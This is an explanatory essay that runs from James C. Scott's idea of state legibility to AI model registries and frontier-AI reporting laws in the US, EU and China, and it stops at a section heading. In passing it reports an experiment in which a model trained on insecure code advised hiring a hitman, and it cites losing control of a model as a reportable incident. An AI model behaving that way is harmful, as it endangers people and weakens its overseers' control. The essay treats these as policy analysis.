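# State Legibility and AI Registries: Control, Domination and Contestable Oversight

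## How states make people, land and trade legible

Legibility is the degree to which a state can identify, count and compare what it governs, using standard records. A census makes a population legible, and a land register does the same for fields and their owners. The political scientist James C. Scott (1998) gave the word this meaning in *Seeing Like a State*, a history of how European and colonial governments came to know their subjects, and of the disasters that some governments went on to cause. Legislators in several countries have since passed or proposed laws requiring developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to register their models, or to tell an authority how much computing power they use, what their safety tests found and what has gone wrong. Such laws make a new industry legible to officials. People disagree about whether officials need these records to control the industry.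 They also disagree about whether the records give officials a power that nobody can check, or whether oversight under published rules allows others to challenge the officials. Both disputes draw on Scott's history and on his distinction between official records and how rulers use them.

### What early states could not see

Scott first set out to explain why states have so often been hostile to people who move around, such as nomads, hill farmers and runaway serfs. He came to see efforts to settle them as attempts to arrange a population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling. He called the premodern state "partially blind". Its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests or whereabouts, and often could not establish who a person was. They also lacked a common unit into which they could translate what they did know.

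In seventeenth-century France, the state's ignorance of its subjects made its rule clumsy but not mild. According to research that Scott cites, communities frequently paid nothing towards the main direct land tax, and none paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown covered the shortfall by forcing its subjects to lend it money, selling offices and quartering troops on towns, often ruining them. An official who does not know what a district can bear will ask too little of one place and provoke a revolt in another.

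Part of the problem was that measures varied from place to place. In the eighteenth century a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 in Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. A minister who wanted to compare regional grain prices, say to head off a shortage, first had to work out what each district's units meant. Lords who could not openly raise feudal dues could benefit from this variety by enlarging the basket in which peasants paid them. The historian Witold Kula, on whom Scott relies here, estimated that the bushel for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. When commoners drew up their grievances on the eve of the Revolution, they consistently asked for equal measures, while the clergy and nobility were silent on the subject. The metric system therefore suited the tax office, but it also deprived landlords of a way to raise dues. Ordinary people were still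 slow to adopt it, and as late as 1828 it was more common in official use than in daily life.

Land was harder to make legible, because in many villages nobody owned a field in the sense that a tax office requires. Scott describes Russian villages where a household might farm ten to fifteen scattered strips, which included every kind of ground the village had. The villagers reshuffled the strips as families grew or shrank. The arrangement was simple to them, but an official could not match a plot to a taxpayer. Governments solved this problem with the cadastral map, which surveys every parcel of land at a fixed scale, and a register that lists the owner of each numbered lot. With these, a clerk who had never visited the district could work out whom to bill.

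States also needed a way to tell people apart. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no inherited surname, and an English tax collector might find that 90 per cent of the men shared six first names. In the Florentine tax census of 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott interprets this pattern as a sign of the state's reach. It is good evidence, although the pattern could also have arisen because townspeople dealt with more strangers. The Florentine officials eventually gave up the effort because of the expense and popular resistance.

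Scott finds the same procedure behind all these devices. Officials fix a common unit or category, such as the hectare or the surname, count and classify each case under it, and then add the cases up. This gives them facts that nobody had before, such as how many men of military age live in a province, or how tuberculosis varies with income and district. A census does this for a whole population. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban urged Louis XIV to hold one every year, so that the king could review his realm in an hour without leaving his office. Facts gathered this way cover only what interests the officials who collect them, describe a single moment, and treat unlike cases as alike.

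### The Philippine surname decree

On 21 November 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería y Zaldúa, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Hispanic surnames. Most had no permanent surname, and many took their baptismal names from a small stock of saints, which Clavería thought caused great confusion. Scott remarks that the confusion was largely Clavería's own, since Filipinos had adequate ways of tracing descent. Clavería wanted a civil register, and he said openly that it would supply statistics, guarantee the collection of taxes and the performance of compulsory labour, and stop people from migrating without permission or hiding from the tax collector.

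Clavería's government issued an alphabetical catalogue of some 61,000 surnames, which its compilers took from Spanish personal names and from words for plants, animals, minerals, places and the arts. Each town received a few pages from which its families got their names, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. In the Bikol region, surnames still follow alphabetical order from town to town, with A at the old provincial capital and B and C along the coast. Clavería also wanted each local official to keep a table with eight columns: tribute owed, communal labour owed, first name, surname, age, marital status, occupation and exemptions. A ninth column was for changes, which officials had to submit for inspection every month.

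The scheme's backers thought the list might cost as much as 20,000 pesos to create and would bring in 100,000 or 200,000 pesos every year afterwards, so it would pay for itself in roughly five to ten weeks of collection. But these estimates came from people promoting the scheme, and Scott gives no figure for what the register actually raised. What happened next is also a reason to doubt the forecast.

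Clavería foresaw that people might ignore their new names. He ordered schoolteachers to let pupils address one another only by their official surnames, and he threatened unenthusiastic teachers with punishment. Few children went to school, so his rule on documents probably mattered more. It barred priests, military officers and civil officials from accepting any petition, application or deed that used another name, and it made any such document void. A farmer who kept his old name could not register a sale of land under it, so nobody had to arrest him to enforce the change.

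The renaming fell well short of the plan. Some local officials sent in incomplete returns and others sent none. Scott takes the survival of names such as Magsaysay and Macapagal as a sign that the exercise never reached part of the population, but such names could also have survived because the catalogue included some local-language names and the rules exempted certain families with established surnames. A more instructive failure was that officials rarely entered each person's previous name beside the new one, as they were supposed to. Older property and tax records used the old names, so officials found it exceptionally difficult to trace a holding or a tax payment back beyond the change. Wider adoption of the new names therefore made the older records less useful to them.

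A census in 1872 failed completely, and the government did not attempt another until just before the revolution of 1896. Yet by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos had names from the catalogue. Scott attributes this to the state's growing role in people's lives. As people dealt with government offices more often, they had to use their official names more often.

### Abridged maps and their uses

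Scott compares official records to abridged maps, which must leave out nearly everything because a map as detailed as the city would be as large as the city. He also argues that such records can remake what they describe once officials act on them. The Directory, which governed France in the late 1790s, began to tax houses by their number of doors and windows. The number was a fair proxy for the size of a house, and an assessor could count the openings without going inside. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible, a response that any rule based on a countable proxy invites. The treasury could recover its losses by raising the rate, but Scott holds that the effects of the dark houses on rural health lasted more than a century.

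Land registers changed who had rights to land. Once a surveyor recorded a single owner for a parcel, neighbours with customary rights to graze animals or gather wood there had nothing to show a court. In colonial India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to the land. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French paperwork occasionally became landlords of whole villages. Scott attributes this power to the people who use the map, backed by courts and police, and not to the map alone. Where they could not enforce the new arrangements, people kept using the land as before. After the Russian land reform of the early twentieth century, for example, some peasants consolidated their farms on paper but kept working the same strips.

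Leaving things out of a record can also cause practical problems. In a 2010 debate on his book in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott returned to the case of foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who calculated timber yields from a standard tree. They or their successors then planted forests to match, with one species of one age in straight rows. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost. Then growth fell sharply, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and dead wood that rebuilt the soil, none of which had appeared in their tables.

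Registers that help officials tax and conscript people also help them run public-health campaigns, relieve the poor and watch political opponents. Scott's example of a benefit is the US disease-control agency in Atlanta, which first identified toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through its network of sample hospitals. In a simpler example from the Cato Unbound debate, people in Durham, Connecticut, call a road the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, a name also used for roads in several nearby towns. The name Route 77 avoids this confusion when an injured driver calls an ambulance. At the other extreme, Amsterdam's statistics office produced a map of Jewish residents under Nazi occupation in 1941. Scott comments that the same capacity could in principle have served to feed those people. He says legibility is morally neutral and its worth depends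 on the purpose. Even if he is right, there is still reason to worry, because a new government may use existing files for a different purpose.

### Four conditions for disaster

Scott did not hold that legibility produces catastrophe by itself. His cases of catastrophe include Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages. For a disaster on that scale, he argued, four things must come together:

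1. The administrative ordering of nature and society, which is to say legibility and the simplification that goes with it.
2. A high-modernist ideology, Scott's name for an uncritical faith that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
3. An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design.
4. A civil society too weak to resist, typically after war, revolution or economic collapse.

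A later chapter restates the list as three, by folding the administrative ordering into high modernism. Nothing much turns on the difference.

If all four of Scott's conditions are necessary, proof that a government is building a register establishes only one of them. A country with working courts, opposition parties and organised citizens will normally lack at least two of the others. Scott accepts this, and says that high-modernist plans could even spur reform where planners in a parliamentary society had to negotiate with organised citizens. He describes legibility as vital to welfare and freedom as well as to the designs of a would-be despot.

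Scott's four conditions are for full-scale disaster, but states can do a good deal of harm short of that. The window tax needed no utopian ideology, and it outlived several French regimes. A register may therefore do lasting damage even in a country that runs no risk of a Great Leap Forward. For such cases Scott recommends weighing the benefits of each intervention against its harms, but his evidence is of limited help because he gathered only schemes that failed, from many countries and centuries. These cases can help explain how failure happens, but they can't establish how often registers lead to it.

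### Transparency, surveillance and infrastructural power

Legibility differs from public transparency, which means disclosure to everyone. Scott's officials see things that people without authority do not, and he likens them to highway patrolmen in mirrored sunglasses. A tax office may know every citizen's income and publish nothing. Sometimes a ruler would rather not have the figures at all. Scott notes that Napoleon avoided a census after 1806 for fear that it would show what his wars had done to the French population.

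Surveillance means watching particular people or organisations over time to detect or influence what they do. Police can follow a suspect without standard records, and a land registry may hold millions of entries without anyone watching the owners. Scott also distinguishes records from surveillance, listing political surveillance among the things that simplified records made easier, along with public health and poor relief.

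The sociologist Michael Mann introduced the term "infrastructural power" in 1984 for a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout society. He contrasted it with despotic power, a ruling elite's ability to impose its will on society. An emperor might be able to execute a courtier on a whim but not collect a tax in a distant province. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot execute people on a whim, but their officials can tax wages at source anywhere in the country. Mann counted standard weights, measures and currency among the foundations of infrastructural power, along with literacy, transport and communications, and centrally organised services. Legibility is thus only one part of infrastructural power and cannot replace the others. Clavería had his catalogue and his decree, but not enough local officials who would fill in the columns. Neither legibility nor infrastructural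 power amounts to domination, which in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense is subjection to a power to interfere that one cannot check.

### Hayek and the market as a simplifier

*Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, by the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), praises Scott's book but criticizes it for not acknowledging its debt to Austrian economics. Friedrich Hayek, the best-known economist of the Austrian school, had argued decades earlier that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in pieces, scattered among people on the spot, and that no central planner can collect it. DeLong thought Scott had rediscovered this argument and extended it to cities, forests and villages. He counted six index entries for Hayek and none for Ludwig von Mises, who had attacked central planning as early as 1920. DeLong thought Scott feared that acknowledging the debt might look like an endorsement of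 free-market politics. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, considered this fear needless because one can accept Hayek's argument about planning and still support the welfare state.

This complaint is about credit and doesn't undermine Scott's account of how registers work. The dispute about markets is more substantive. Scott says that his criticism of a certain kind of state doesn't justify unregulated markets, because large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity and reduces quality to quantity. The difference, he says, is that for capitalists simplification must be profitable. He claims that his conclusions apply to market-driven standardisation as much as to bureaucracy. DeLong called that claim "at best undemonstrated". He pointed out that shoppers buy bland, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that firms that try to eliminate the need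 for skilled workers usually fail and lose ground to firms that value skill.

In the Cato Unbound debate, the editors quoted the political scientist Henry Farrell, who argued that long-distance trade depends on standard grades of goods, and that sorting goods into grades destroys the local knowledge that Hayek prized. Timothy B. Lee, a technology-policy scholar, answered that standards compete in a market, whereas a standard set by the state has no rival. The political theorist Jacob Levy added that a high price may press a farmer to sell his land, but not in the way an army does. He asked Scott to explain when markets flatten local life on their own and when they do so with state power behind them. Scott replied that coercion is mostly a matter of degree, then shifted to inequality, arguing that large firms turn their wealth into influence over legislatures and regulators. That may well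 be true, but it is a different argument from the one about simplification. The participants generally agreed with his modest claim, that firms also standardise and discard knowledge as they do so. DeLong's verdict still seems right on the strong claim, that the failures of state planning hold the same lesson for markets.

In the same exchange, DeLong also addressed whether illegibility protects people from an overmighty state. His answer was "perhaps" and "sometimes". But in the sixth century the Roman emperor Justinian could not see, or could not stop, great landlords who hired away his soldiers and used them as private enforcers. One tenant, Anoup, wrote to beg his landlord for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor's poor view of the countryside left Anoup in the landlord's power. Scott agreed that local practices often include oppression. By the same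 reasoning, an industry that officials cannot see into may still contain people with a great deal of power over others.

### Terms for the AI case

AI companies differ from Scott's villages in one important way. A village was illegible because its customs fitted no standard unit, whereas a company that trains a large model can already count its chips, running hours and costs in standard units. The open matter is how much of this it must pass on, and to whom. Laws and proposals on the subject rely on a few terms:

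- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each law defines it differently, and a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next.
- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Because the numbers are enormous, people write them as powers of ten: 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.
- An AI registry is an official list on which a developer must enter a model, a system or the company itself. The public may or may not be able to read it.
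- A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send an authority specified information, once, at intervals or after an incident.
- A licence is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. A developer with only a reporting duty sends in the information and carries on. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for an answer, and the answer may be no.

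## What AI registries and reporting laws record, and who can see it

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, applies Scott's concept to frontier models. She treats registration as a rule that no person, property or product can legally take part in a jurisdiction until a government agency knows of it. She retells Scott's history of land maps and official surnames but draws a more favourable lesson from it. Scott dwells on people who lost their customary rights when surveyors drew the map. Hadfield points out that a land register also lets an owner borrow against a house, and that anyone with a claim against a company can use a company register to find where to serve legal papers. US law already requires registration of cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. Hadfield found it striking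 that no US registration regime dealt specifically with AI, a gap that New York and Illinois will begin to fill in January 2027.

### Hadfield's proposed registry

Hadfield argues that until about 2022, officials could see most AI through the products that contained it. If a bank used a model to score loan applications, regulators already knew the bank. The large language models that followed ChatGPT are less legible, partly because companies can build an almost unlimited range of products on a single model. Governments regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it, and she thinks the same reasoning applies to models and the products built on them.

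No one, including the developers, can fully predict what these models will do. Hadfield mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code, and it then advised people unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Trade secrecy adds to the difficulty. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and an inventor who wants a patent must publish how the invention works, but academic researchers cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model and experiment on it.

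A registry would help much more with trade secrecy than with unpredictability, because officials can learn from it only what developers already know. Hadfield answers that officials would at least see every developer's disclosures side by side, which no company can do.

Hadfield first set out the registry design in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), written with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. They proposed that governments register generative models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Hadfield has since explained that this threshold marks the point where officials can no longer see what is going on, not where models become dangerous.

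A developer would have to disclose the following to the registry:

- the model's size, meaning the training compute, the quantity of training data and the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts)
- the nature and sources of the training data
- the tests it ran on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

It would not hand over the model or the data files, and it would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. But an incomplete or deceptive disclosure would bring penalties, including removal from the registry.

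Only the government would see these disclosures, because Hadfield and colleagues wanted to protect trade secrets. They contrasted their plan with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield compares their plan to tax, where officials see commercial details that nobody expects them to publish. She thinks public transparency is a worthwhile but separate aim, which other laws can pursue in parallel.

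Another of their arguments supports wider disclosure than a confidential registry would provide. In 2023 they wrote that it was "not democratically legitimate" for companies alone to know how these models work. The registry would extend that knowledge to one government office, and voters would learn only what the office chose to share.

The most distinctive part of the plan is its rules for customers. The 2023 version would make it unlawful for a company, an individual or a government body to use the services of an unregistered model. Hadfield's later version requires commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, much as an employer must check that a new recruit may work in the country. Officials would not have to track down every unregistered model, because a developer without a registration would struggle to find customers. Foreign developers would also have to register to sell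 in the market.

Because buyers must keep checking that a model is registered, officials could also use registration as what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the models in question, and customers would legally have to stop using them. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check the registration each time it sends a request to the model. She leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines should also have to check. Suspending a downloaded model would work only if the business obeyed the law, because no outside company could refuse its requests.

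The off-switch gives the registry more power than its modest disclosure duties suggest. A developer could launch a model without approval, but officials could later stop its sale by suspending the registration. Hadfield says that "significant enough risks" could justify a suspension. She does not say who would decide, what evidence they would need or how a developer could appeal.

She also proposes a register for AI agents, systems that can carry out a task such as running an online shop with little supervision. That register would be public so that someone who signs a contract with an agent can find the person or company responsible for it if they later need to sue.

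### Other designs for sharing information

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) sets out a fuller version of the plan. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. They would also describe their hardware, security measures and how they monitor the model after release. A developer that failed to comply would pay a percentage of its annual turnover.

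McKernon and colleagues recommend keeping standards and licences out of the registry. They argue that methods for testing AI are too immature for officials to enforce a standard with confidence. They also deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But the uses they list for it include licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches. These positions are compatible, since a registry has little value unless it leads to further action. Still, a promise to keep registration and licensing separate holds only until a legislature decides to combine them.

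*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Hadfield and researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes sharing information according to who needs it. Only the government would receive details of training runs, methods and planned uses. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety-test results, accounts of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive them, so that no company could learn from its rivals' mistakes while hiding its own.

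Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the scheme's weak point, which is that its categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it can also make the product better, so it isn't clear whether rivals should see it. They suggest that the government bodies that receive the information need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and concede that governments will have to build this combination over time.

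In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. They warned that proposals for regulating AI often do not match the harm their supporters have in mind. For a registry, the warning applies most clearly to harms that depend on how a customer uses a model. Officials who read an entry giving the model's size and test results would learn little about a landlord who uses the model to reject tenants.

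### The US federal rules of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The department sent a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that would require quarterly reports.

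The draft rule covered activities rather than products. A company would have to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. It would also have to report acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and connections between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a 10²⁶ run would take a million seconds, or about twelve days. It would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. Officials would therefore know about the machines before anyone used them for a run of that size.

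Reporting would begin with an email, due on fixed dates in January, April, July and October. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

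The questions had to cover how the company protected its training from attack, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. They also had to cover anything else about safety, reliability or national security that fell within the order, and the bureau could add topics. Under the draft rule, a company would learn exactly what it had to disclose only when the questions arrived, whereas the Spanish governor of the Philippines had fixed his eight columns in advance.

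The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, a trivial amount of work for a company that can afford such a training run.

The draft rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. The Act bars officials from publishing what companies tell them unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. It also lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The rule itself gave the government no power to stop a training run.

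This legal basis also gave the reports a second purpose. Besides learning about safety, the bureau wanted to make sure that military suppliers could obtain the models and to judge whether the government should stimulate their development. A company's red-team results, collected for safety, might therefore also inform a decision about weapons procurement.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a draft, but the Defense Production Act remained in force. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to use the act again, this time to require reports on the dangers of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). An executive order in June instead created a voluntary scheme for federal access to models before release. The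 group soon complained that only tech companies knew the scheme's rules, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

No federal reporting law is in force, but three states have passed their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the states dropped stricter requirements. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the three state laws includes that requirement.

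California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the most of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Anyone can read these documents, but companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

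Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, which makes them harder for Californians to read than a company's promises.

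The duty on internal use covers the period before a model is deployed, which a registry like Hadfield's could miss because she would require registration only from developers that want to deploy a model in the country. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

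New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Act's frameworks and model reports as identical to California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. A report must give the date, a short description and why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and must state whether it involved internal use of a model.

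New York has also added a register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years and when the model changes hands. According to the legislative summary service PolicyRisk, the statement covers business names, addresses, significant owners and three contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. After a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

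New York's ban on operating without a statement resembles a licensing requirement. But the penalties are for missing or false statements, not for models the office dislikes, so the scheme is closer to registration. However, the office decides what information a statement must contain, so it could require more.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its disclosure statements begin in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will have to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is at imminent risk. The agency will also receive regular summaries of risks from internal use.

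Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act gives private citizens no right to sue, and it exempts some of the information from the state's freedom-of-information law, as the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 notes. The state's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2029, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft. Until then, people in Illinois may have to rely on companies and the press to learn what the agency has been told.

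### The European Union's two lists

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates separate lists for models and for the systems that people build with them. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

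The Commission must publish a list of these models, but it keeps most of what it knows about them confidential. Developers must keep technical documentation, including the training compute and a description of the data, and hand it over on request. They must also report serious incidents. Notification has far greater consequences for developers than being named on a public list, because the Commission can demand further information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, if necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

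The other list is a database of systems that the act classes as high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring, education or policing. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, with safety requirements elsewhere in the act. An entry identifies the provider, the system and its purpose. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. The act originally set August 2026 for registration to start, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems.

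The public will be able to search most of the database. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. Police forces have an understandable reason to keep their methods from suspects, but the public therefore sees the least in areas where officials have the most power over individuals.

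### China's filing system

China began registering algorithms under rules it issued in 2021. Whether a provider must register an algorithm depends on the algorithm's likely influence on the public, not on its training compute. The rules cover systems with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", such as a news feed that selects what millions of people read. According to McKernon and colleagues, a provider must submit its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. They think the main aim is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

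The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes lists of registered algorithms and their providers, but not the full self-assessments. Chinese citizens can therefore find out that a company has registered an algorithm, but not everything the regulator knows about it.

Rules from 2023 require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to go through a further procedure, which includes a security assessment. Hadfield cites a draft security standard from 2024 under which a model had to answer a certain percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly", and she describes it as governing the licensing of AI models. "Licensing" seems the right word, even though Chinese officials speak of filing, because a provider has to satisfy the regulator before offering such a service to the public.

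### Registration, reporting, inspection and licensing

The table compares the regimes by the unit they count, what developers must disclose, who can read it and what officials can do with the record.

| Regime | Unit | What developers disclose | Who can read it | Power attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's proposal | Frontier model on the market | Size, data, tests, known capabilities and risks | Government | Suspension, which bars customers from using the model |
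| US draft rule, 2024 (never in force) | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or large computing cluster | Plans, security, control of weights, red-team results, answers to further questions | Government, with a narrow exception | Inspection, subpoenas and sworn testimony |
| California, from 2026 | Frontier model and its developer | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, internal risks | Public for frameworks and model reports; government for the rest | Civil penalties |
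| New York, from 2027 | Frontier model and its developer | Much as in California, plus owners and contacts | As in California, plus a public list of filers | Ban on operating without a filing; fines |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | Frontier model and its developer | Much as in New York, plus audit results | Public for frameworks and model reports; government for much of the rest | Outside audits; civil penalties |
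| EU, general-purpose models | Model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the Commission designates | Notification, technical documentation, serious incidents | Public for the list; Commission for most details | Evaluation, fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| EU, high-risk systems | AI system, by use | Provider, system, purpose and status | Public, except for sensitive state uses and critical infrastructure | Checks and corrective orders by national authorities |
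| China | Algorithm or generative service that may influence public opinion | Provider, use, self-assessment; security assessment for generative services | Public for the lists; regulator for the rest | For generative services, permission to launch |

Registration, reporting, licensing and inspection often come together, but a legislature can choose any of them without the others. In an inspection, someone other than the company checks whether its report is true.

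California requires reporting but has no register. New York adds a register, and Illinois adds both a register and an outside audit. The US draft rule combined reporting with the government's existing power to inspect, but a company could have started a training run without permission as long as it answered the questions. The European Commission can inspect a general-purpose model and order its withdrawal, but the developer needs no prior approval. Of these regimes, only China's rules for generative AI require the regulator's consent before a public launch. Hadfield's registry would begin with registration and reporting, but once officials could suspend an entry, they would have much of the power of a licensing authority.

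How much officials know is therefore a poor guide to what they can do. China's basic algorithm filing requires much less technical detail than the US draft rule would have. Combined with the security assessment, though, it lets Chinese officials keep a chatbot off the market. American officials could have known about a dangerous training run for six months, but the draft rule would have given them no power to prevent it.

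Inspection matters because most of these records consist of what companies say about themselves, and a company may leave out a bad test result. McKernon and colleagues accept that developers have reasons to avoid reporting, including the fear of further regulation, and they rely mainly on fines and on customers who check for registration. Customers can see whether a model is registered, but they cannot tell whether its confidential entry is accurate. An auditor or a government tester is more likely to find out.

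### Two proposals from 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes compulsory federal testing of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate the models. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Developers would also report incidents and undergo annual audits, and a federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

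*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes going further. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, these developers would file a confidential report on how much of their research AI systems do, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that a human checks. They would also report any major change within four business days. They would have to publish a summary only of the section of the quarterly report on safety, evaluation and oversight. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies' safety practices, and no company would be penalized merely for a truthful disclosure.

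The group would also let senior federal officials halt the development or use of a model in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Hadfield's off-switch would give officials a comparable power to take a model off the market, but her proposal sets no such deadline or standard of evidence.

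## What a compute threshold leaves out

The three US state laws and the EU's rules on general-purpose models all start from a model's training compute. If it is low enough, most of the duties don't apply. Scott compared official records to abridged maps, and this single number omits what the model can do, who uses it and how much computing power it consumes after training. Legislators still had good reasons for choosing training compute.

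### Why regulators count operations

A legislature that wants to catch dangerous models before release needs something it can measure before anyone knows what the models can do. Training compute meets that need because a developer can calculate it from its plans. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, so one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 10²⁶ operations. The developer can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. If 100,000 chips each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach the same total in about 29 days. An official who doubts one figure can check it against the other, or against the chip orders and the electricity bill.

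Compute was also a tolerable proxy for capability, because for years models trained with more compute were generally better. The largest training runs were so expensive that a high threshold exempted universities and small firms.

The choice of 10²⁶ in particular had less justification. The Biden administration introduced the figure in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Officials therefore set the threshold before anyone had been able to test a model above it. The centre, a technology-policy think tank, sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

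### How the line drifts

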